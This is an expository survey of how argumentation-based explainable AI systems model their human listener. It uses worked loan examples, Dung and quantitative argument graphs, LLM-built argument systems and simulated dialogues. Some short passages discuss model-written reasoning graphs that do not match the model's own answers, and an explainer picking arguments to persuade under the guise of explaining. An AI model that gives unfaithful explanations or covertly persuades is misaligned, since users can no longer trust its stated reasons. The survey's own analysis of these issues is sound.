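# Models of the human listener in argumentation-based explainable AI

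## Arguments, explanation dialogues and models of the listener

A bank's AI system refuses two applicants a loan on the same grounds, and both ask why. The first does not know that the bank compares income with the monthly repayment, so he needs to be told about that comparison. The second knows the rule but thinks the bank forgot the rent from a flat she lets out, so she needs to hear why the rent did not count. The explanation has to start from what each applicant already knows.

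Explainable AI studies how AI systems can give people reasons for what they do. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other. Miller calls the agent that explains the explainer and the person who receives the explanation the explainee. One of the main findings is that explanations are social, in that explainers shape them according to what they believe the explainee believes. When a designer builds such beliefs into a machine, they form a user model, which is the explainer's representation of what the explainee knows, believes, values or finds convincing.

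Some explainable AI systems present arguments and counterarguments, often in a dialogue where the user can reply. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys such systems for film recommendation, classification, planning and scheduling, among other tasks. To choose which argument to give, a system needs some model of the listener. If that model is wrong, the explanation may not address what the user wanted to know.

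### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Much of this work goes back to Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set aside what arguments contain and kept only the record of which argument attacks which. An argumentation framework is a pair, a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. The loan case needs three arguments:

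- A: The bank should refuse the loan, because the applicant's income is too low for the repayments.
- B: The income figure is wrong, because it leaves out the rent from a flat.
- C: The tenant has given notice, so the rent will stop before the first repayment.

B attacks A, and C attacks B.

A "semantics", in this literature, is a rule for working out which arguments a rational agent can accept. Dung's rules rest on defence. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks everything that attacks the argument. Write F(S) for all the arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension, which is the most cautious of Dung's answers, is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite framework one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

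- F(∅) = {C}, since C has no attackers and needs no defence.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, since C attacks the only attacker of A.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, and the calculation stops.

The refusal stands, and the objection about the rent is defeated. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* calls it reinstatement when C defeats B and so restores A, and notes that every Dung-style system embodies this pattern.

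Suppose the applicant has not heard about the tenant's notice. Her graph contains only A and B. On that graph, F(∅) = {B} and F({B}) = {B}, so A is not accepted. She applies the same rule as the bank but reaches the opposite conclusion because her graph is missing one argument. The table lists what an explainer would have to tell various listeners before they would accept A.

| Arguments the listener knows | Grounded extension | What the explainer must add |
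|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | A |
| A | {A} | nothing |
| B | {B} | A and C |
| A and B | {B} | C |
| A, B and C | {A, C} | nothing |

Presenting all three arguments to every listener would give the right verdict in every row. It would also introduce the listener in the second row to an objection he had not thought of, along with the reply to it, without changing his position.

*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) states the idea generally. An explainee observes something that their own beliefs cannot account for, and an explanation is whatever information, when added to those beliefs, justifies the observation for them. In the fourth row, that is C alone. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) takes a similar view, using the example of a robot that has put a birthday cake on the patio. Several pieces of the robot's knowledge could explain the choice. Mentioning a fact the user lacked shows them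 where their view differs from the robot's, while mentioning one they already share shows only that they agree on that point.

The system can also lack an argument that the human has. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a medical system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats effectively. A physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication. This attacks the argument about effectiveness and can reverse the recommendation.

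Grounded semantics often accepts neither of two conflicting arguments. Dung's example is the Nixon diamond, in which one argument concludes that Nixon is an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican and the other that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so both have attackers and F(∅) is empty. Dung's preferred semantics instead selects the largest sets that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. Here there are two, one for each argument. The accepted arguments therefore depend on the semantics as well as the graph, which matters when the reasoner is a person whose semantics nobody has specified.

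### Support, and what is inside an argument

In Dung's frameworks, the only way to help an argument is to attack its attackers. But three payslips showing the applicant's income help A without attacking anything. Bipolar frameworks therefore add a second relation, support. Some versions also replace the verdict of in or out with a degree of strength, and quantitative bipolar frameworks give each argument a starting strength as well. Some evidence suggests that people need the second relation. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) asked participants how the statements in a dialogue were connected, and they saw positive links that defence alone could not explain.

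Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, object that a graph of letters and arrows is not enough for a real explanatory dialogue, because a system must know what its arguments contain to express them or build new ones. They use deductive arguments, which are built from a knowledge base, a finite set of logical statements representing what an agent holds true. An argument for a claim is a set of premises from the knowledge base such that the premises entail the claim, they do not contradict each other, and no smaller subset of them entails the claim. The premises must be consistent because contradictory premises entail every claim. The minimality condition excludes irrelevant premises, such as the applicant's age in an argument that depends only on income.

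Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, give an example of two conflicting arguments. One argues for a from the premises b and "if b then a". The other argues for not-a from the premises not-c and "if not-c then not-a". Suppose a means "the refusal is right", b means "the income is below the limit" and c means "the applicant has no guarantor". The bank then cites the applicant's income to defend the refusal, and the applicant cites her guarantor to dispute it. Each argument attacks the other because the four premises cannot all be true together.

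Attack in this sense is always mutual. In the loan graph, A and B therefore attack each other, as do B and C. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and learning C no longer reinstates A. Deciding which arguments to accept requires something beyond the graph. Tang and colleagues attach probabilities to the arguments, while Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues rely on rules for conducting the dialogue.

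### Explaining, persuading and finding out

People exchange arguments for different purposes, and the purpose decides what counts as success. The standard classification comes from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who in 1995 distinguished six types of dialogue by their starting situation and their goal. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reproduce the list. A persuasion dialogue begins with conflicting points of view, and each side tries to bring the other round. In information-seeking, one party lacks a piece of information that the other is in a position to give. An inquiry begins with general ignorance, and the participants look together for a proof. (The other types are negotiation, deliberation and quarrelling.)

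All of these dialogues can occur at the bank. An applicant who asks which documents count as proof of income is seeking information. If nobody knows whether a missing payment arrived, she and the clerk may conduct an inquiry. If she argues that the bank should reverse its decision, she has entered a persuasion dialogue.

The 1995 table has no separate row for explanation. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, treats explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party to another. He distinguishes it from argument by whether the statement in question is in doubt or the listener already accepts it. An argument is meant to remove a doubt, while an explanation is meant to help someone understand what they already take to be a fact. For example, "Cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes" is an explanation, since nobody doubts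 that cows digest grass.

The loan applicant's case shows why the test is harder to apply than it looks, as Walton concedes of many real cases. She accepts that the bank refused her but may well doubt that it was right to. "Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for an explanation of the fact or a justification of the decision, and often the person asking wants both. Research on explanation by argument deals with cases where the two overlap, which is one reason its papers borrow so much from the study of persuasion.

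A person can understand a decision without agreeing with it. In the dialogues of Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, the explainee's closing move is "understand", which they chose deliberately instead of "agree". They also use the explainee's knowledge base in an unusual way, to represent what the person thinks the *explainer* knows, and it may be empty at the start. So the applicant can come to see that the refusal follows from the bank's premises, including one about tenants who have given notice, and still think that premise is silly because flats in her street find a new tenant within a week. The exchange has then succeeded as an explanation, even though it hasn't persuaded her.

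These goals call for different user models. An explainer needs to know what the user does not understand. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), for example, describes the explainer's goal as filling gaps in the explainee's knowledge base. A persuader needs to know what will convince the user. The same dialogue can shift between explanation and persuasion. Walton and Macagno regard such shifts as legitimate when the new dialogue serves the old one or both parties accept the new goal, and as a source of fallacies when one party hides a private goal behind the original dialogue. By that standard, a system that offers an explanation but picks its arguments for their power to convince may be making an illegitimate shift.

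### What a user model can hold

Early expert systems mostly had no user model. When a user asked why a system had reached a conclusion, it printed the chain of inferences behind it. Walton calls this a trace explanation, and it may not enlighten a person who lacks the system's knowledge. A "deep" explanation also draws on the user's knowledge base, so the system has to work out what the user does and does not know.

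The simplest thing to record about a listener is which arguments she knows, and the table above records only that. But a person can know an argument without believing it. The applicant may have heard that her tenant gave notice but think he will change his mind, as he did last year. Belief also comes in degrees. In Polberg and Hunter's example, a mother disagrees with her eight-year-old daughter staying the night at a friend's house, but disagrees far more strongly with her going alone to a heavy metal concert. A model limited to accepted, rejected and undecided cannot represent that difference.

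Research on persuasion offers the fullest list of what a user model may contain. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) lists beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions, and concentrates on beliefs and concerns. A concern is something that matters to a person, whether they want to keep it or bring it about. Two of the paper's examples show the difference between beliefs and concerns. In the first, a student hesitates to join a programme for giving up smoking. She may believe that quitting will make her anxious and too thin, or that it will make her overeat and put on weight. The health adviser has to guess which, since the reply to one fear does not answer the other. In the second, a volunteer raising money for a hospital stops a passer-by who is probably a professor. The professor would be equally ready to believe that donations pay for cancer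 research and that they pay for hearing equipment. The volunteer mentions research first, guessing that it is closer to the professor's concerns.

A listener's expertise affects the level at which an explanation starts. Walton imagines Arlene showing Bob, a newcomer, how the office photocopier works. She assumes that he has used photocopiers before and explains only the peculiarities of this one. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) calls for an "audience model" along these lines, covering who the audience is and what they already know, and revised as the interaction goes on. It leaves open, among other questions, how a system should represent such knowledge internally.

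Values can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon considers two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it for the sake of equality, and the other opposes this because society should reward enterprise. Each understands the other's argument, and may even accept it as sound, but they still disagree. Bench-Capon's framework assigns each argument a value and adds a ranking of the values. An attack defeats its target unless the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's. The argument for the tax rise therefore defeats its rival for someone who ranks equality above enterprise, but is defeated by it for someone with the opposite ranking.

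*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) notes that the literature on these frameworks calls such a ranking of values an audience. The number of possible audiences grows quickly with the number of values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) uses three values, sustainability, economics and traffic, which already allow six complete rankings.

An explainer does not always need to know which audience it faces. Bench-Capon takes a case from moral philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, uses some of Carla's while she is out. Carla is diabetic too, so he puts her life at risk. Of six arguments based on life or property, the argument that Hal must replace what he took remains acceptable whichever value the listener ranks higher, so an explainer could give it to anyone. If Carla is instead a pharmacist who does not need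 insulin herself, the argument that Hal endangered her no longer applies. The answer then depends on how the listener ranks the two values, so knowing that ranking helps the explainer. Only someone who ranks life above property can accept that Hal owes nothing.

Every user model also includes, explicitly or not, a way of judging arguments. The loan calculation assumed that applicants reason by grounded semantics, and the evidence for that is poor. The technical report *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) compared people's judgements with several formal rules. The best predictor was CF2, a semantics that builds on maximal conflict-free sets and does not require defence in Dung's sense. Participants' knowledge of the world kept interfering with the experiment, which was meant to isolate the effect of attacks, but a user model needs to represent that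 knowledge.

Polberg and Hunter's experiment shows in more detail where the formal model fails. They showed participants dialogues in five stages and asked at each stage how far they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements were related. Participants interpreted the relations in ways the designers had not intended and drew on personal knowledge that they did not necessarily disclose. New and correct information did not always change their beliefs. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory and its results indicative, but each finding is a way the repair in the loan case could fail. The applicant may not see the tenant's notice as an answer to her point about rent, or she may have another, undisclosed reason. Hadoux and colleagues therefore do not assume that users follow Dung's rules. They try to predict how a person is likely to respond rather than prescribe how the person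 should.

### What "predetermined" can mean

Tang and colleagues write that existing work on explanation by argument typically relies on "predetermined human user models". The complaint is fair, but "predetermined" can refer to the content of the model, the list of listeners the system can consider, or the rule by which the model changes.

Fixed content is the most obvious case. The bank's designers might write down that every applicant knows A and B and has not heard C. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues criticise most work on model reconciliation for fixing the user's assumed knowledge in this way. Model reconciliation explains a decision by giving the changes to that assumed knowledge that would make the decision follow. If the assumed knowledge is inaccurate or incomplete, the explanation does not fit the user. An applicant who already knew about her tenant's notice, and whose real objection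 concerns her guarantor, is told about the tenant again.

A more careful design leaves the content open and fills it in through the dialogue. It still needs a hypothesis set, the list of possible listeners from which it chooses. For example, a system could observe which arguments a resident accepts and infer which of the six rankings of sustainability, economics and traffic fits her best. If she cares most about noise, none of the six describes her, and further observation won't change that. The system will still choose the ranking closest to her answers, perhaps with growing confidence.

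The updating rule determines how the model changes when the person speaks or hears an argument. A crude rule would mark C as believed as soon as the system had stated it, and would then compute that the applicant accepts the refusal. That conclusion could be wrong, since Polberg and Hunter's participants did not always change their minds on hearing something new and correct. The rule can cause this error even if the system started with a perfectly accurate model of the person.

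Persona, the system that Tang and colleagues propose, learns what a user believes but keeps the vocabulary and the form of the updating rule fixed. It describes the user by probabilities over possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every basic statement, so three basic statements give eight worlds. Persona begins by giving each world the same probability, so it presumes nothing about what this user believes, and it revises the probabilities as arguments come in. The user and system share a fixed set of basic statements, and Persona cannot represent a consideration outside that set. The updating rule has the same form for all users, with two parameters that Tang and colleagues fit to data from the individual.

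## How an argument graph becomes an explanation

The three arguments in the loan graph were written by hand. An AI system that explains its own decisions needs a method for turning its computations into a graph and a rule for calculating a verdict from that graph. It needs both before it can choose which arguments to give a particular person. A user model guides that choice, but the method and the rule already determine what the person can see and dispute.

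### Calculating the strength of an argument

Many recent systems use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), a graph in which arguments can support other arguments and each argument has a starting strength, called its base score. The base score is usually a number between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics is a rule that combines these scores into a final strength for every argument.

One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Take an argument with base score v₀ whose attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ. The combined strength of the attackers is

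vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The same formula gives the combined strength of the supporters, vₛ. The argument's final strength is then:

- v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ), if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters
- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ), if the supporters are stronger

The calculation starts with the arguments without attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works towards the claim in dispute. Attackers lower an argument's score towards 0, and supporters raise it towards 1. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75. If one attacker already has strength 1, a second adds nothing.

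### Where the graph comes from

Some recommenders already weigh reasons in a way that is easy to represent as a graph. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, give the example of a system that recommends films by aggregating reviews. One argument supports the recommendation, and another supports that argument. The system can turn this graph into a dialogue by first giving only the direct reason, then replying with the argument behind it if the viewer attacks that reason.

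Neural networks take more work to turn into argument graphs because nothing inside them looks like an argument. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) draws a graph from a language model that is judging whether a statement is true. At each of its many layers, the model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or piece of a word. *Latent Debate* treats each hidden state as an argument and converts it into probabilities for the words "True" and "False", which give the argument a direction and an initial strength. States connected in the network support each other if they lean the same way and attack each other if they lean opposite ways. A gradual semantics then carries the strengths forward to a final verdict, which matched LLaMA-13B's decisions up to 97% of the time.

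A third method has a language model write the arguments in ordinary sentences, then uses a formula to decide whether the claim is true. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask a model for one short argument in favour of a claim and one against it. They can repeat the request for each of those arguments, which gives a tree of seven, including the claim. The model then rates its confidence in each argument. DF-QuAD uses these ratings as base scores to calculate the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

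One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. When asked directly, the language model Mixtral answered "false". It then wrote a supporting argument, which it rated 0.85, and an attacking one, which it rated 0.70. The combined system gave the claim a strength of 0.75 and answered "true". DF-QuAD would have given only 0.575 if the claim had started with a neutral base score of 0.5, so the model must have rated the claim itself at about 0.71.

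Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical set only. The argument-graph method was about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the medical claims, GPT-4o scored 83% with one argument on each side and 85% with chain-of-thought. But in the version that scored 83%, the model also rated the claim. With the claim's base score fixed at 0.5, so that only the arguments could decide, accuracy fell to 74%. Asking GPT-4o for its confidence in each claim, with no arguments, gave 82%. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's prior opinion of the claim, and the graph contains no reasons for that opinion.

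*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents instead. A search tool retrieves passages about a claim, and a language model labels each one as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The model also marks which passages support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. On public health claims, with ten passages per claim and GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, ArgRAG was right 89.8% of the time. The same model was right 83.8% of the time with no documents and 67.0% when it answered directly from the passages. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG prompts it for an answer without building a graph, so there is no graph to explain the result.

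ArgRAG can also put the graph into words. It names the strongest supporter of an accepted claim and adds the strongest attacker after "even though". For the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance, the explanation cites studies that found better attention, even though other research found no gain in reaction time. ArgRAG selects both arguments by its own scores, so every user gets the same sentence, including a reader who already knows the attention studies well and wants to hear about reaction times.

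Both systems build a new graph for every claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system, ArgEval, that instead builds general graphs in advance and reuses them. ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each treatment, with a condition for when each argument applies. For each patient, ArgEval extracts details such as age and tumour location, removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score for each treatment.

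The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88.2% of these answers, while the same language model matched 86.3% when they asked it directly. Other versions did much worse, with one matching only 44.3%. The researchers suggest that results vary between versions because a fault in a general graph affects every patient to whom the graph applies.

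### Disputing the verdict

A person who disagrees with one of these systems can change its graph and have the verdict recalculated, a property researchers call contestability. In one case from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict to "true".

Freedman and colleagues also define contestability formally. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd, so an attack on an attacker is pro. Adding a pro argument or raising its base score must never weaken the claim, and adding a con argument or raising its base score must never strengthen it. DF-QuAD satisfies these conditions, which still allow a change to have no effect, as when a user adds a second attacker beside one that already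 has strength 1. Another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions.

ArgRAG uses quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of a claim's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. If the result E is negative, the claim's strength is v₀ − v₀ × E²/(1 + E²), where v₀ is its base score. In the coffee example, the claim initially has a strength of 0.67. Suppose a user trusts the study against coffee far more than one of the studies in favour, and challenges the result by setting their base scores to 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. After recalculation, the two supporters have strengths of 0.09 and 0.5, and the attacker has 0.89. E is then −0.3, and the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.09/1.09 = 0.46, so the system rejects it.

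*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts these operations on a web page. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add attackers and supporters, or type an objection into a chat for the system to turn into an argument. The designers limited generated graphs to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading people. *GroundWork* (2026) also records where each part of its graph came from, so users can trace an argument to its source before disputing it.

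In most of these systems a correction affects only the current case, but ArgEval's general graphs let it carry over to other patients. For one elderly patient, a version of the system ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the base scores of several arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two details about surgery that the system had failed to extract correctly. These changes fixed the recommendation for that patient and raised the match rate over the whole dataset from 80.1% to 87.8%. But the researchers knew the right answer when they made the correction, and a clinician's mistaken correction would spread to other patients in the same way.

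In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using weighted argument graphs to rank several options, such as treatments, instead of recommending one. They want the ranking to stay stable when the evidence or its weights change slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing rules ensure this. If they do not, two users who disagree only slightly about the evidence could get opposite rankings.

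None of this requires a user model. The user adapts the explanation by editing it, which avoids wrong guesses about what they believe but leaves the work to them. An edit is also ambiguous. Someone who lowers the score of an argument about side effects may know the argument is false, or may accept it and care little about side effects. The system makes the same change to the graph in both cases. If it applied that change to other people's explanations, it could treat a personal preference as a correction of fact.

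Little is known about how well people can inspect and correct the arguments. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations as a next step, and the ArgEval paper also left user studies for later. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether doing so might take longer than making the decision without the system.

### Does the graph reflect the system's reasoning?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output. Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful because a fixed calculation leads from the graph to the verdict. Yin and colleagues go further and call explanations from such systems faithful by definition. This holds for the calculation but not for the language model that supplied the arguments and scores. In the Kepler example, the user can see how 0.85 and 0.70 affected the verdict, but not why the model produced those scores.

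A language model can also write a graph that has little to do with its answer. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests this with graphs of calculation steps, which a computer can run to get an answer. When the researchers prompted the small model Qwen3-4B to write such graphs for one set of problems, running the graphs gave the right answer only 5.17% of the time. The model's own written answers were right 56.53% of the time, so most of those correct answers cannot have come from the graphs. After training designed to make the graphs and answers agree, the graphs gave the right answer 67.93% of the time and the written answers were right 67.63% of the time. This result is a reason to doubt any graph that a model writes alongside its answer, although the graphs tested were not argument graphs.

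The text a model writes may also leave out some of its reasoning. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) found that researchers can recover much of the structure of a model's reasoning from its hidden states, but that the model's text expresses only part of this structure.

Systems that calculate the verdict from the graph avoid the mismatch because they don't use the answer the language model would have given by itself. Their graphs explain the combined system's verdict, which may differ from the language model's own answer. In the Kepler example, the graph leads to "true", so it doesn't explain why Mixtral answered "false".

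Chen and colleagues try to explain the language model as it is. They point out that a simpler system can imitate a model's outputs without sharing its internal structure, so they build their graph from the model's own layers and hidden states. However, the 97% figure measures agreement between decisions, so it is weaker evidence that the graph captures how the model reached them. The graph is also of limited use in a conversation. Chen and colleagues describe its arguments as metaphorical, and a loan applicant would find it hard to dispute a hidden state. For now, most graphs whose arguments people can dispute belong to systems designed around those graphs.

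### When the listener has a graph too

So far, only the system has had a graph, and the person has just edited it. Rago and colleagues give the human a graph as well. In their argumentative exchanges, each agent has a private QBAF about the same claim, its own rule for calculating strengths, and a scale that divides those strengths into negative, neutral and positive stances. With scores from 0 to 1, a strength below 0.5 is negative and one above 0.5 is positive. The agents are in conflict if their stances differ.

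The exchange also has a public graph, which at first contains only the claim. The agents take turns adding attacks or supports from their private graphs, and cannot withdraw them later. Each agent learns what the other contributes and chooses a base score for any argument new to it, but keeps its base scores for the arguments it already knew. The exchange is resolved when the agents' stances agree, and unresolved if the agents stop contributing before then.

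Rago and colleagues use only letters for the arguments in their main example, but the letters can stand for claims in the loan case. Let e be the claim that the bank should grant the loan. The machine and the applicant both know a, that the applicant's income is too low, and b, that she repaid her earlier loans. The machine also knows c, that her tenant has given notice. The applicant also knows d, that the income figure leaves out the rent she receives, and f, that her repayment record goes back ten years.

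| Argument | Machine's base score | Machine's final strength | Human's base score | Human's final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, the claim | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.712 |
| a, attacks e | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| b, supports e | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c, supports a | 0.6 | 0.6 | unknown to her | |
| d, attacks a | unknown to it | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f, supports b | unknown to it | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

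Both agents use DF-QuAD. For the machine, c strengthens a to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The claim then has strength 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336, so the machine is against the loan. For the applicant, d weakens a to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and f strengthens b to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The claim then has strength 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.712, so she is in favour.

The machine now tells her about the tenant's notice, and the effect depends on the base score she gives it:

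- If she gives c a base score of 0.2, a rises to 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.48. (The paper prints 0.32 here, but its figure for the claim agrees with 0.48.) The claim falls only to 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.48) = 0.648, and the conflict continues.
- If she gives c a base score of 1, a rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88. The claim falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × (0.88 − 0.6) = 0.432, and the conflict ends.

By the same formulas, her stance changes if she gives c a base score above about 0.56. Base scores stay private, so the machine has no access to the score she will choose and can only offer the argument and check whether her stance changes.

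### Choosing what to say next

Rago and colleagues define three ways for an agent to choose its contributions. A shallow agent gives its strongest arguments that directly attack or support the claim, up to a fixed number. This resembles a single-shot explanation. A greedy agent gives one argument per turn, choosing the strongest one that helps its side anywhere in the public graph. A counterfactual agent also gives one argument per turn, but picks the one it calculates would change the claim's strength the most.

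The difference appears when the applicant, who gave c only 0.2, replies. Her strongest remaining argument is d, the missing rent, at 0.6. If she is greedy, she will use it. Even if the machine gives d the same score that she does, the claim's strength for the machine rises only from 0.336 to 0.42, which is still against the loan. If she is counterfactual, she tries both arguments on the public graph with her own scores. She finds that d would raise the claim by 0.216 and f, her long repayment record, by 0.24, so she uses f. For the machine, b then rises to 0.7 and the claim to 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.7) = 0.546, which is in favour of the loan. Although f is weaker than d, it raises the claim more because of its position in the graph.

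The applicant used her own scores in her calculation because she could not see the machine's. Similarly, a machine that generates counterfactual explanations has no separate user model, so it in effect uses its own scores for the arguments in place of the listener's.

### Experiments with simulated humans

Rago and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated exchanges for each combination of settings to compare these behaviours. They generated random graphs of 30 arguments and gave the machine and the human 15 each, with random base scores. They randomly assigned each agent one of four rules for calculating strengths and kept only pairs whose stances on the claim differed. They modelled confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, by subtracting a constant from the score the human gave each new argument.

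| Machine's behaviour | Simulated human | Reduction in human's scores for new arguments | Machine's score for new arguments | Exchanges resolved | Share of these that the machine won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 1 argument | Silent | 0 | n/a | 5.4% | 100% |
| Shallow, up to 4 | Silent | 0 | n/a | 13.9% | 100% |
| Shallow, up to 4 | Silent | 0.2 | n/a | 8.6% | 100% |
| Greedy | Counterfactual | 0.2 | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
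| Greedy | Counterfactual | 0.2 | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Greedy | Counterfactual | 0.2 | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.2 | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

The results at least partly supported all five of the researchers' hypotheses. One was that a shallow machine would resolve more conflicts if it could give more arguments. It did, up to three arguments, with no clear gain beyond that. Another was that confirmation bias would make conflicts harder to resolve. With a reduction of 0.4, the shallow machine resolved only 5.3% of conflicts.

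Their third hypothesis was that a greedy machine facing a human who argues back would do better than a shallow machine facing a silent one. The greedy machine resolved 18.8% of conflicts, compared with 8.6% for the shallow one. With a limit of four arguments, it resolved 11.9%, still a significant improvement, but with a limit of three it resolved 9.8%, which was not. Both the machine's behaviour and the human's changed in this comparison, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the machine.

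The fourth hypothesis concerned how readily the machine accepts what the human tells it. Giving the human's arguments a base score of 1 instead of 0 raised the resolution rate from 18.8% to 55.5%, but most of these resolutions came from the machine conceding. Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that the machine won about 15 of every 100 exchanges when it gave the human's arguments no weight, and about 11 when it accepted them fully. A high resolution rate can therefore mean that the machine accepts whatever the human tells it, which is unhelpful if the human is wrong.

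Finally, Rago and colleagues expected a counterfactual machine to do better than a greedy one. It resolved 48.4% of conflicts, compared with 42.2% for the greedy machine, and won about 20 of every 100 exchanges, compared with 13. The greedy machine made the contribution that would have moved this particular human the most 37.5% of the time, and the counterfactual machine did so 50.5% of the time. The strongest argument was often not the most effective one. Knowing more about the human's private scores could help even the counterfactual machine choose better, and the researchers suggest adding a model of the human in future work.

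No people took part in these experiments, and the simulated human is simpler than a real one in ways that affect the results. Its opinions are supplied as a QBAF, and Rago and colleagues do not address how to obtain one from a person. Its way of judging arguments and its scores for familiar arguments never change. A real applicant might hear about the tenant's notice and start to doubt her own point about the rent, but the simulated one can only recalculate with its score for that point unchanged.

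Both agents must also agree on which arguments attack or support which others. Polberg and Hunter's experiment suggests that a person might not see the tenant's notice as support for the bank's objection. Rago and colleagues leave the effect of this assumption on real conversations to future work.

The simulation also treats confirmation bias crudely, lowering the score of every new argument by the same amount regardless of its content. A real applicant may readily believe that her tenant is leaving but reject any criticism of her repayment record. A machine given only her average scepticism could not determine which of those arguments to use.

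## Explaining to an assumed listener

The machine in those simulated exchanges could not see the human's graph. Researchers in automated planning had earlier assumed the opposite, that the explainer has a full description of what the human believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complained that earlier planning systems explained their decisions only in terms of their own knowledge, which amounted to a soliloquy. Such explanations may suit an engineer who knows the system well, but most users have a different model of the task. The paper proposes model reconciliation, which corrects the user's model until the decision makes sense in it.

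### Correcting the user's picture of a task

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block somewhere, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger expects only three steps and wonders why the robot tucks its arm.

A planning system works from a description of the task, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The user's version differs from Fetch's in three places. She does not know that:

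- moving requires a tucked arm
- moving requires a lowered torso
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

R is the robot's description, H is the user's version, and π is the robot's plan. C(π, H) is the cost of that plan according to H, and C\*(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan according to H. The plan needs explaining if C(π, H) is greater than C\*(H). If every action costs 1, the user thinks that Fetch's plan costs 4 and that the cheapest plan costs 3. An explanation is a set of edits to H that narrows this gap, and a complete explanation closes it. Here the first fact is enough, because once the user knows that moving requires a tucked arm, her cheapest plan also costs 4.

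To find the shortest complete explanation, the system starts from H and tries edits until π becomes an optimal plan. Each edit must bring H closer to R, so it can only add facts that R contains or delete facts that R lacks.

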